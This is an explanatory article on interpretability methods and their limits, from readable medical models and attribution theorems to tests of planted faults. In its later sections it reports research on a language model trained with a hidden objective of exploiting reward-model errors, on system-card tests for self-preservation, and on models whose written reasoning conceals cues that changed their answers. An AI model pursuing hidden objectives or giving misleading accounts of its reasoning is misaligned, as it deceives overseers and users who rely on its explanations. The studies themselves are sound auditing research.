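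A less accurate but readable rule-learning program produced the rule that patients with a history of asthma had a *lower* risk of dying from pneumonia. The team asked its doctors, who thought the pattern was probably real, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana's account for the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that these patients died less often than others.

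The rule therefore predicted correctly for asthmatics who received intensive care, but the project wanted to use the predictions to decide whom to admit. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent asthmatics home, withholding the treatment that had made their risk low. A test on held-out patients could not expose this danger, because those patients had received the same care as the ones in the training data.

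The team was sure that the neural network had learned the same pattern from the same data. The team knew several ways to correct the network for asthma, such as retraining it without asthmatic patients, but rejected it because nobody could tell what else needed correcting. If pregnant women also received especially aggressive care, for example, the network might have rated pregnancy as protective. The project instead chose logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single weight that anyone could find and change.

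Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a GA²M on one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 facts about each. The model had 56 terms and an AUC of 0.857, slightly better than two opaque models made of many decision trees (0.846 and 0.849) and logistic regression (0.843). Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the original project had not noticed. The odd shape of the heart rate curve led the researchers to discover that the data contained no heart rates between 40 and 120. Whoever recorded the data had apparently entered all normal rates as zero.

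An expert can repair such a model by setting the asthma term to zero or redrawing its graph. Because each term averages zero over the training patients, removing one does not shift the average prediction. But zero is not the right value, since asthma is dangerous for untreated patients, and the data contain too few of them to show how dangerous. Whether the pattern is a fault depends on the model's use. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2022) calls the unrepaired model good for health insurers, who want to predict deaths under existing care.

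This is better evidence for the safety claim than the husky experiment because nobody had planted the fault, though it is still a single case. The team could see the pattern because the rule was readable, but they also needed doctors who knew how hospitals treat asthmatics.

### Summaries of opaque models

If a model is too complicated to read, a program can summarise how its outputs vary with its inputs. The statistician Jerome Friedman introduced the partial dependence plot in 2001. To draw one for income, a program gives everyone in the data the same income, leaves their other inputs alone, averages the model's outputs, and repeats this for each possible income:

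PD(v) = (1/n) Σ f(v, other inputs of person i)

For the lender, taking good income away from everyone leaves half the applicants with 50 points and half with 20, an average of 35. Giving everyone good income raises the two halves to 70 and 30, an average of 50. The approval threshold is 45, so the first half are approved and the second half refused either way. But the plot for income shows only the average, which rises from 35 to 50 and crosses the threshold, so a reader would wrongly conclude that a good income can turn a refusal into an approval.

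Drawing a separate line for each applicant would prevent this mistake. Plotting the share of applicants approved, which is 50 percent at both incomes, would also prevent it.

Partial dependence has another problem when inputs are correlated. To calculate the plot's value at an income of £200,000, it assigns that income to every loan applicant, including students with part-time jobs, and the training data may include no one like them. Accumulated local effects, a method by Daniel Apley and Jingyu Zhu, avoids most such combinations. It divides income into narrow bands, moves each applicant's income only from the bottom to the top of its own band, averages the resulting changes in the model's output within each band, and adds up these averages from one band to the next.

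Comparing real applicants with different incomes would also avoid impossible combinations, but it would mix up the effects of income and debt. Suppose again that 80 percent of applicants with good income have low debt and 80 percent of the rest have high debt. Applicants with good income average 62 points and the rest average 26, a gap of 36, but 21 of those points come from debt. Accumulated local effects attribute only the other 15 to income, the same as partial dependence, since a yes/no input has just one step.

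A surrogate is a readable model trained to imitate an opaque one. A program runs the opaque model on many inputs and fits a readable model, such as a short decision tree, to the outputs. A tree fitted to the lender's decisions needs only the question about debt to match every decision. But a surrogate can also match most outputs for the wrong reason. If an analyst has no data on debt, and income and debt are correlated as above, the rule "approve applicants with good income" agrees with 80 percent of the lender's decisions, although income affects none of them.

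Local attributions can also be combined into a global summary, usually by computing Shapley values for many people and averaging the absolute values so that positive and negative ones don't cancel out. As the table shows, the same summary can mislead or inform depending on whether it describes the lender's scores or its decisions.

| Summary | For the score | For the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence on good income | Rises from 35 to 50 | 50 percent approved either way |
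| Partial dependence on high debt | Falls from 60 to 25 | Falls from 100 to 0 percent approved |
| Surrogate tree with one question | 25 with high debt, 60 without | Refused with high debt, approved without |
| Average size of Shapley values | Income 7.5, debt 17.5 | Income 0, debt 0.5 |

### Rudin's argument for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that for high-stakes decisions such as parole and medical treatment, developers should replace opaque models with readable ones rather than try to explain them. An explanation that matched a model in every case would be the model itself, so a separate explanation must be wrong in some cases. If it is right in 90 percent of cases, the person reading it can't tell whether her case is in the other 10 percent.

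Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Its formula is proprietary, so outsiders cannot read it to check whether it uses race. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model that included race to COMPAS's scores, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS may not use race at all. Race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a model that uses race can imitate one that does not, just as the income rule above imitates a lender that looks only at debt.

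COMPAS also requires more than 130 facts about each defendant. If clerks mistype 1 percent of them, about 73 percent of forms will contain at least one error. It ignores the seriousness of the current offence. If the rule were readable, a judge could see that omission at once and allow for it. On data from Broward County, Florida, COMPAS was about as accurate as the three-rule list.

The premise that a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere holds for surrogates and other approximations of a whole model, but not for every local explanation. The counterfactual "With low debt you would have scored 70" is exactly true of the lender's model, though it leaves out most of the model. Rudin's objection to counterfactuals is instead that they don't help a person combine the model's output with facts the model lacks.

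#### Accuracy

Rudin disputes the common objection that readable models are less accurate, calling it a myth for structured data with meaningful inputs. Her theoretical reason is that a finite dataset often permits many different models of nearly equal accuracy, known as the Rashomon set. The larger and more varied this set is, the more likely it is to include a simple model. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, algorithms run on the same data differed in performance by at most 1 percent, while readable results helped the team find errors in the data and improve its predictions by more than that. In a 2018 contest, the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin's team instead submitted an additive model that was as accurate as the black boxes, and won a prize.

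Later evidence on tabular data mostly supports Rudin. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), an explainable boosting machine scored 0.8430 on a health survey, and the best of nine alternatives, a large pretrained model, scored 0.8440. The boosting machine took 0.1 seconds to score 88,413 people, while the pretrained model took over 19 minutes. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) reports that a single tree about five questions deep can often match a model that combines many trees. However, *XNNTab* (2025) introduces a neural network for tables that outperformed standard interpretable models on nearly all the datasets tested. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 pharmaceutical tasks in which opaque models were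 more accurate by a limited margin.

A developer therefore has to train both kinds of model to learn how much accuracy, if any, is lost by using the readable one on a given task. One of Rudin's two policy proposals would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are. The stronger proposal would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. Rudin expects resistance, because a company can't charge for each use of a rule that fits on an index card.

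#### Readability at scale

A model in a readable form can still be too large to read. Caruana and colleagues also trained a GA²M to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It used 3,956 inputs, had 4,456 terms and matched the best opaque model, with an AUC of 0.783. The researchers showed the six terms that added most to the risk of each of three patients, rather than the whole model, and reported that usually fewer than 100 terms matter for any one patient. At this size, the global description was in practice a set of local explanations, though these were faithful to the model.

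Individual terms can also be hard to read. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the surfaces learned for pairs of inputs are often so irregular that practitioners can't check them against what they know. Koike instead restricts every surface to a single smooth hill. On six datasets, the resulting model was about as accurate as a standard GAM and nearly as accurate as GA²Ms.

#### Images and text

Sparse rules make little sense for pixels, and Rudin concedes that computer vision has no clear definition of interpretability. The proposed solution is a network that compares parts of an image with parts of training images. To identify a bird, for example, it compares parts of the photograph with a typical sparrow's head or throat and adds up the weighted similarities. The network calculates its classification from these comparisons, and such networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary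 ones they were built from. But ordinary network layers still compute the similarities, so a reader can see which parts matched without knowing why the network scored them as similar.

Rudin gives no comparable example for text. Nobody has built a readable model that can write or converse as well as a large language model. People who want a description of a language model depend on what its developer publishes and on research into its internal parts.

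### Datasheets, model cards and system cards

A document can describe a model that nobody can read, and it can include facts that no formula contains. For example, the lender's score table shows exactly who gets a loan, but not how many borrowers later default, whether the lender tested the model on self-employed people, or whether anyone should use it for mortgages.

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets in 2018, based on the datasheets that accompany electronic components. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues followed with model cards in 2019. The companies that build the most capable models now publish longer system cards.

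| Document | Subject | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | A dataset | Why and how people collected it, what it contains, cleaning and labelling, suitable uses, distribution, maintenance |
| Model card | A trained model | Developer and version, intended and unsuitable uses, training and test data, performance overall and for separate groups, ethical concerns, caveats |
| System card | A model together with its safeguards | Outline of the training, tests for dangerous abilities and harmful behaviour, results of attempts to break the safeguards, remaining risks |

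The breakdown by group is the most distinctive part of a model card. A lender's card might show that the model is right for 85 percent of applicants overall but only 70 percent of those under 25. Unlike the score table, that figure could help a loan officer decide when to double-check the model's prediction.

System cards concentrate on what a model might do if misused or left unsupervised. OpenAI's card for GPT-4, published in March 2023, describes how outside experts probed the model for false information and for help with weapons and cyberattacks, and what the company did in response. Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 adds tests for hidden goals and attempts at self-preservation. Such cards report what testers observed in the situations they tried, but rarely explain how the model produced the behaviour. The developer writes the card and decides how complete it is.

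### Reading a network's internal parts

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what the parts of a neural network compute. The obvious part to start with is the neuron, a unit that combines its inputs into one number, called its activation. If each neuron stood for one recognisable concept, researchers could label every neuron and trace how they interact.

Early results were discouraging. Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding, because many respond to seemingly unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore trained second networks, called sparse autoencoders, to separate the mixed concepts into cleaner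 features. Like any surrogate, a sparse autoencoder only approximates the original model.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who had helped establish the older view, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread this evidence. He now thinks that the famous neuron detects V-shapes, which cat faces and car fronts share. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 percent of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately, and that about another 7 percent have two related jobs. In 2023, his project at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable in the older model GPT-2 XL. He now puts that figure at about 70 percent, based on a sample of 500 neurons, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Because both figures describe the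 same model, the rise suggests that better tools and a different standard account for much of the change.

Two studies from November 2026 support parts of this view. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, looked at what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them. One neuron's inputs look unrelated, since they include a password-cracking tool and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds the name "John" in both cases. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent of sampled cases or fewer. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, used AI agents to write descriptions of neurons. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 percent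 accuracy. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons mix unrelated concepts.

According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata's definition of "a single meaning" is too loose. Nanda also doubts that labels for neurons can guarantee a complete picture, since neurons that look harmless might do something harmful in combination.

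The size of a whole-model description can be an obstacle even if every label is right. Tigges and colleagues found that they could switch off the weakest 92 percent of the neuron activations they studied at each step with little loss of performance. But in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured 23 models and found that larger ones need more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. For the same allowed loss, the smallest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needs about 14,000 neurons for each word or word fragment it processes, and the largest needs about 286,000. Caruana and colleagues had already given up on showing doctors a whole model with 4,456 terms, each with its own graph.

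## Proofs and tests of whether explanations are accurate

An explanation can help developers and auditors catch a fault before it does harm only if it reflects what the model does. A neural network has no score table like the toy lender's to check an explanation against, so researchers prove mathematically what a type of explanation can reveal and test explanation methods on models whose faults they already know.

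### What attributions can reveal about a model

Developers often treat a feature attribution as the answer to a what-if question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study that used Shapley values to judge which entry criteria for cancer trials mattered. Its researchers concluded that criteria with values near zero had no effect on the survival results. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that such conclusions do not follow in general. A positive attribution also does not imply that raising the input would raise the output.

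To see why, suppose a second lender scores applicants on income alone, and their incomes are spread evenly from £0 to £60,000. Because income is the only input, its Shapley value for an applicant is her score minus the average score. Here are five models the lender might use, with the results for an applicant who earns £30,000.

| Model | Effect of an extra £1,000 near £30,000 | Her score | Average score | Shapley value of income |
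|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 point | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| B | −1 point | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| C | None | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| D: like A from £20,000 to £40,000, on average 15 points lower elsewhere | +1 point | 50 | 40 | +10 |
| E: like A from £20,000 to £40,000, on average 15 points higher elsewhere | +1 point | 50 | 60 | −10 |

A pay rise would help the applicant under model A, hurt her under B and make no difference under C, yet income has a Shapley value of zero in all three. A pay rise would have the same effect under models A, D and E, but income's Shapley value differs between them because they give different scores to people whose incomes are far from hers.

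The theorem extends this to models with many inputs, under three conditions.

1. The attribution method is complete and linear. Complete means that the shares add up to the gap between the model's output and its average output on the comparison data. Linear means that if a model just adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input gets the attribution its own effect would get alone. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both requirements.
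2. The comparison data include values outside the range that the what-if question covers.
3. The type of model is flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size usually are.

Now take any two behaviours, such as a score that rises with income and one that falls, and any rule for telling them apart from the attribution. Specificity is the rule's chance of being right about a rising model, and sensitivity is its chance of being right about a falling one, each for the least favourable model of that kind. The theorem states that

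specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin toss also reaches 1, since it is right half the time in both cases. The proof constructs a model for every combination of local behaviour and attribution, so some rising model and some falling model have the same attribution. A rule that uses only the attribution must answer "falling" with the same probability p for both. It is then right about the falling model with probability p and about the rising one with probability 1 − p, which add up to 1.

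This is a worst-case result, and training might rarely produce such models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For a simple family of one-input models with a randomly drawn coefficient, the sign of the attribution gave the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. For 20 examples per network, they asked whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. They found the true answers by moving the input by up to 10 percent of its range and rerunning the model.

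SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, did much better on some of the five tabular datasets. No method did much better than chance on the three image datasets, but those tests evaluated individual pixels, and people usually read a heatmap by region.

The theorem does not cover some cases. Attributions recover the behaviour of a linear model exactly, and a gradient is reliable for a small enough change. For other questions, a developer can run the model on altered inputs. If the applicant's income rises to £31,000, model A gives her 51 points, B gives 49 and C gives 50, so the developer can see how each model responds to that change. This takes many more runs when many inputs vary together. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would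 detect, with over 90 percent sensitivity and no false alarms, whether a 5 percent change in ten watermark pixels shifts a model's output by more than 1 percent. Their calculation assumes a known limit on how fast the output can change.

#### Anchors and counterfactuals

Anchors and counterfactuals also have limits. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) consider an auditor who knows the type of model and its output for one case. An explanation rules out every model that would have produced a different explanation. They call it informative only if the remaining models form a less complex set, and they measure complexity by how well the set can fit random noise.

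By this definition, gradients and counterfactuals are uninformative about smooth models in general, and SHAP and anchors are uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth. They become informative if the auditor knows the model is simple or stable. For example, a counterfactual is informative if the auditor knows a limit on how fast the output can change, and SHAP is informative for shallow trees. The developer could also vouch that an explanation holds for a whole region around the case.

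Günther and colleagues conclude that nobody can deduce anything tangible from these explanations without such assurances. That is too strong for counterfactuals. "With low debt you would have scored 70" answers the applicant's question no matter how complicated the lender's model is. But an auditor can't infer from it how the model treats other people without knowing something about the model as a whole.

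### Equally accurate models with different reasons

Even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only the model the developer happened to choose. Suppose 40 percent of a lender's applicants have good income and low debt, and all of them would repay. Another 40 percent have low income and high debt, and none would repay. Of the remaining 20 percent, half have good income and high debt, and the other half have low income and low debt. Half of each of these two groups would repay.

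One model approves everyone with low debt, and another approves everyone with good income. Each is correct for 90 percent of these applicants. Both refuse an applicant who has high debt and lacks good income, but for different reasons. The Shapley values for this decision are −0.5 for debt and 0 for income under the debt model, and 0 for debt and −0.5 for income under the income model. Each explanation is correct for its model, and the lender cannot use accuracy to choose between the two models.

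*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) studies this problem using SHAP as its only explanation method. The accurate models it tests agree in their predictions but get different attributions, which the paper traces to the type of model. It also cites earlier work in which SHAP and integrated gradients gave unstable results when researchers retrained the same kind of network from a different random starting point. An auditor who has approved a model's explanations therefore needs to check them again after retraining, even if the model's accuracy hasn't changed.

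### Showing that a decision was wrong

People who want to challenge a decision often look for an explanation that conflicts with common sense. LIME might show, for example, that asking for a larger loan improved an applicant's chances. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) examines three kinds of such conflict and proves that, even if common sense is right, they establish only that the model errs somewhere near the applicant's case.

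- *Counterfactuals and consistency.* Two nearly identical applicants should usually get the same decision. If a counterfactual shows that a trivial change would turn a refusal into an approval, one of the two decisions is wrong, but it may be the approval.
- *LIME and direction.* A larger loan request should not improve an applicant's chances. If LIME gives it a positive weight and fits the model closely enough, some of the model's estimated probabilities near the applicant are wrong. The errors may be too small to change any decision.
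- *Anchors and sufficient reasons.* Suppose a certain salary should guarantee approval, but an anchor with 95 percent precision predicts refusal. If more than 5 percent of nearby cases meet both conditions, the model decides at least one of them wrongly, though not necessarily the applicant's.

Almost every model makes errors somewhere, so showing that a model has made one is weak evidence against a particular decision. The theorems do not cover Shapley values, but Freiesleben and colleagues argue that a counterfactual version of Shapley values depends on cases too far from the applicant to establish even a nearby error.

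They identify three better kinds of evidence. The first is disagreement among equally good models. Suppose a lender's training process, repeated 100 times with different arbitrary choices, produces 30 models that approve an applicant and 70 that refuse her. If approval is the right decision given her data, 70 models are wrong, and if refusal is right, 30 are. A model drawn at random from this process is therefore wrong about her with a probability of at least 30 percent:

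probability of error ≥ min(share that approve, share that refuse)

This assumes that the lender's data about her are accurate. If they contain an error and the model would approve her with the correct values, she has another ground for reversal, and she could check this by rerunning the model. The remaining kind of evidence is information the model never considered, such as her debt being a bridging loan due to be cleared next month.

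Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave out ethical objections, such as a complaint that a model uses a protected characteristic. An explanation may be more useful for these, since they concern how the model reached its decision rather than whether the applicant would repay.

### Randomizing a model's weights

Tests with known answers check more directly whether a method works. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised one for heatmaps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down to the input. This destroys what the network has learned, so a heatmap that depends on that learning should change.

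Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when the researchers randomized the network's layers. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced the same maps no matter how much of the network was random. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomized several blocks of layers, but the pattern of positive and negative values lost its correlation with the original almost as soon as they randomized the top layers.

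In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and had networks memorise them. These networks reproduced the shuffled labels for more than 95 percent of the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as positive evidence. The researchers compare such maps to the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using any model or training data. Judging heatmaps by eye is risky because outlines of the object look like a sensible explanation.

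A method that fails these tests on a given kind of image is no use for debugging models of such images. Passing does not show that a method is accurate, since a heatmap can depend on the weights and still misrepresent what the model does. The results also depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these pictures, plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and gave clearly different maps for a random network. The original failure may therefore be partly due to using pictures with only one object to highlight.

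### Disagreement between methods

Developers who don't know which method to trust often try several. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation tools. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed. Nearly all accepted that the numbers from different methods were not comparable, but they objected when methods disagreed about which features mattered most, their order or the direction of their effect. One recalled a loan denial where a bankruptcy contributed to the denial in one explanation and weighed against it in another.

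Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into measures. Feature agreement, for example, is the share of top features that two explanations have in common, so if three of the top five match, it is 0.6. Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four datasets and found frequent disagreement. Sarpong and Commey summarise the results as median rank correlations below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Krishna and colleagues also showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists. In 86 percent of the responses, the data scientists used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know what to do.

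Many of these disagreements are not errors. Sarpong and Commey point out that methods often compute different quantities, and that a disagreement is informative only if the methods use the same baseline, treatment of missing inputs and way of altering the data. For the applicant with good income and high debt, SHAP gives income +6.25 points and LIME can give +13.3, and both figures are calculated correctly. A method that gives different answers on different runs with the same settings is more worrying.

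A comparison of explanation methods should first measure how much their results vary with the random seed. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) does this by running Kernel SHAP and LIME on the same 120 cases with several seeds before changing anything else. It then changes how the data represent a number such as age and records whether the prediction changes too, because an attribution that shifts with the prediction may still be accurate.

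Agreement between methods doesn't prove that they are accurate either, as *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) notes. Two methods can make the same error. With a black baseline, for example, SHAP and integrated gradients will both assign no influence to a black pixel, even if the model relied on it.

Developers can also use benchmarks to choose an attribution method. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) compares methods on artificial tabular data and two familiar real datasets, and finds that none is best under all conditions. It recommends that software for building models let users choose the method and show them how faithful each one has proved to be. A developer who picks SHAP because it is popular may get a plausible explanation that is less accurate than one another method would give.

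### Confirming a suspected fault

Image models sometimes learn shortcuts called spurious cues, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations reveal them. They used models for hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs. Some of the models relied on a planted cue: a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. The researchers confirmed this reliance by adding the cue to other images, which moved more than 85 percent of them into the linked class in these models and fewer than 10 percent in the others.

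Heatmaps highlighted the tag in images that contained it. On a similarity scale where 1 means a heatmap that marks only the tag, integrated gradients scored 0.67 for the faulty hand X-ray model, but also 0.46 for the clean model, which ignored the tag. For the dog photographs, plain gradients scored 0.71 for the faulty model and 0.76 for the clean one, so a developer could not have told from a highlighted tag whether the model was faulty. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

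Concept activation did better on visible cues. The user names a concept, such as "hospital tag", and a program estimates how much a class's score depends on it. The technique detected the tag and the stripes, with fewer false alarms than the heatmaps, but it can only test concepts that somebody thinks of.

The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, how strongly they would recommend a dog classifier for use. They warned some participants about possible spurious cues. The table gives the median answers on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

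| Shown with the predictions | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning | Clean model, no warning | Clean model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Concept activation | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people more doubtful about the faulty model, but only those given both a warning and the concept scores rejected it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that explanations can confirm that a model relies on a visible cue if the developer already suspects this and chooses images and an output class that would reveal it.

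### Finding an unsuspected fault

A developer who doesn't suspect the tag may never look at images that contain it, so Adebayo and colleagues also compared heatmaps of faulty and clean models on images without the cue. They report that the heatmaps gave no useful warning. In the tag experiments, though, the similarity between the two sets was only 0.32 to 0.42 for three of the four methods, which is weak by the researchers' own standard, so the heatmaps evidently differed, but not in a way that pointed to a tag.

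Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, tested whether such differences contain usable information. For each of three cues, they built 100 faulty and 100 clean models of simple shapes. They then trained a separate classifier to tell faulty from clean models by their explanations, and tested it on 60 models held out from its training. They also criticise the earlier similarity scores as hard to interpret, because in one of their artificial examples a heatmap of pure noise scored 0.965 and an ideal one scored 1.

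On one set of shapes, the classifier was right 71 to 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It was most accurate with explanations that showed influential training examples, at 80 to 89 percent. On images that neither contained the cue nor belonged to the class linked to it, its accuracy was still 71 to 86 percent with these examples, compared with 59 to 69 percent with heatmaps. People could not see much of the information the classifier used.

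This shows that explanations can contain traces of a fault nobody has noticed, but it is not yet a way to find one. The classifier learned from 70 models with exactly the same cue, and a developer facing a new model doesn't have such examples of the fault.

#### The horse watermark

Explanations have nevertheless uncovered real faults. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, published in 2019 by Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues, describes an image classifier that recognised horses partly by a source tag, which appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures in a standard dataset. The classifier still did well in testing because the test pictures came from the same collection. Heatmaps exposed the fault by highlighting the tag. When the researchers removed the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture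 of a car, the classifier reported a horse.

The researchers used a program to group similar heatmaps so that they didn't have to inspect every one by eye. Pictures in which the tag drove the decision formed separate groups. This is a more promising way to search for unsuspected faults than looking at a few examples, but it works only if the collection includes pictures that trigger the fault. The researchers came to suspect the fault from the heatmaps and confirmed it by changing the pictures. The pneumonia team similarly needed doctors to explain what its readable asthma rule meant.

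#### A language model with a hidden objective

Anthropic ran a larger test in 2025, which it described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Its researchers gave a language model the hidden objective of doing whatever it had learned that reward models would score highly, even when the scores are mistaken. Reward models are programs that rate a language model's answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model for worrying behaviour without knowing the objective.

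Three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective. Between them they used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to provoke unusual behaviour. The fourth team could only send prompts and read the answers, and it did not find the objective.

This is some of the best evidence that auditors can find a fault without a description of it. But the teams knew there was something to find, which an auditor of an ordinary model would not know. The exercise also doesn't show how much explanations contributed, because the successful teams had the training data as well as the model's internals. With only four teams and one model, differences in skill or luck could have affected the results too.

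### Explanation in a safety argument

Engineers who build safety-critical systems normally rely on more than one kind of evidence. In aviation, as McDermid and colleagues describe it, engineers define safety requirements, refine them at each stage of development, and verify that the finished software meets them. Machine learning doesn't fit this process well, because developers train a model, measure its performance and adjust it until the results are good enough. When McDermid and colleagues wrote in 2021, existing standards gave no basis for assurance, or justified confidence that a machine learning system is safe.

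McDermid and colleagues propose explanations as one contribution to that confidence, alongside an account of the choices people made during development. For a self-driving car, the developer should be able to show that the training data covered every kind of road junction in the country where the car will drive. The developer should also justify trade-offs, such as accepting more false alarms from life-size pictures of people on buses to miss fewer real pedestrians. An attribution can show that a model gives weight to some factor, but not that the model should. They also warn that people will place unjustified trust in an explanation that its makers present as more rigorous or complete than it is.

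The tests suggest that developers can use heatmaps to spot possible problems but need experiments to check for them. If a heatmap from an X-ray model highlights a hospital's tag, developers have a reason to investigate, but the clean dog classifier shows that they should not assume the model uses the tag. They can find out by covering the tag on many images and rerunning the model. If the heatmaps look normal, developers still need trials at other hospitals, which may reveal a cue that nobody thought to look for.

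Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Explain to Question not to Justify*, argue that research has concentrated too much on reassuring users and too little on helping developers find faults. A developer can cope with a complicated explanation if it is faithful, and can combine several methods or compare several equally accurate models. They also object to grading heatmaps by how well they match an expert's outline of a tumour. A mismatch may mean the explanation is bad, but it may also mean the model is relying on the wrong part of the image, a fault the developer needs to know about.

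They also reject the common demand to test every new method on ordinary users, who will never see a debugging tool. That is reasonable, but such a tool should still be tested on developers. About half the participants in the planted-cue study by Adebayo and colleagues had trained models themselves, and a heatmap did not lead the group to reject a faulty classifier, even after a warning about spurious cues.

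## Tests of language models that explain their own answers

Asking a chatbot to explain its own answer is probably now the most common way to get an explanation on request, and it takes no extra software. If a chatbot recommends refusing a loan application, for example, the loan officer can type "why?" and get a fluent paragraph about the applicant's high debt.

The language model behind the chatbot generates its explanation the same way as any other text, by processing the conversation so far, including its own recommendation, and producing a likely continuation one word or word fragment at a time. Its training data included many explanations that people wrote for refusing loans, so it can generate a plausible one whatever led to the recommendation. It doesn't have to retrieve the earlier computation to do this, though the network may still hold some usable information about it. Researchers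 therefore need tests to find out how faithful a self-explanation is.

Language models can also write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers train reasoning models to do this at length. Unlike an explanation written afterwards, this reasoning can affect the answer, because the model receives it as input when generating the answer.

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation has explanatory faithfulness if it reports what drove the decision, and causal faithfulness if the answer depends on it. Suppose the loan file contains a note that the branch manager favours refusal. The note may lead the model to write only about the applicant's debt and then refuse the loan because of that reasoning. The reasoning is causally faithful because the refusal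 depends on it, but it lacks explanatory faithfulness because it leaves out the note's effect, so the officer who reads it never learns of that effect.

### Adding a cue that changes the answer

The most common test of explanatory faithfulness has four steps.

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue that points to a different answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C".
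3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to C.
4. Check whether the explanation mentions the cue.

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged the sample questions in a prompt so that the correct answer was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position for the real question. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent, and that the models wrote detailed arguments for wrong answers without ever mentioning the pattern.

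Anthropic tested two reasoning models in 2025 with six kinds of cue, including a user's opinion and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a cue changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Reasoning that left out the cue tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it. Further training that rewarded correct answers modestly increased how often the reasoning mentioned cues, but the gains then levelled off.

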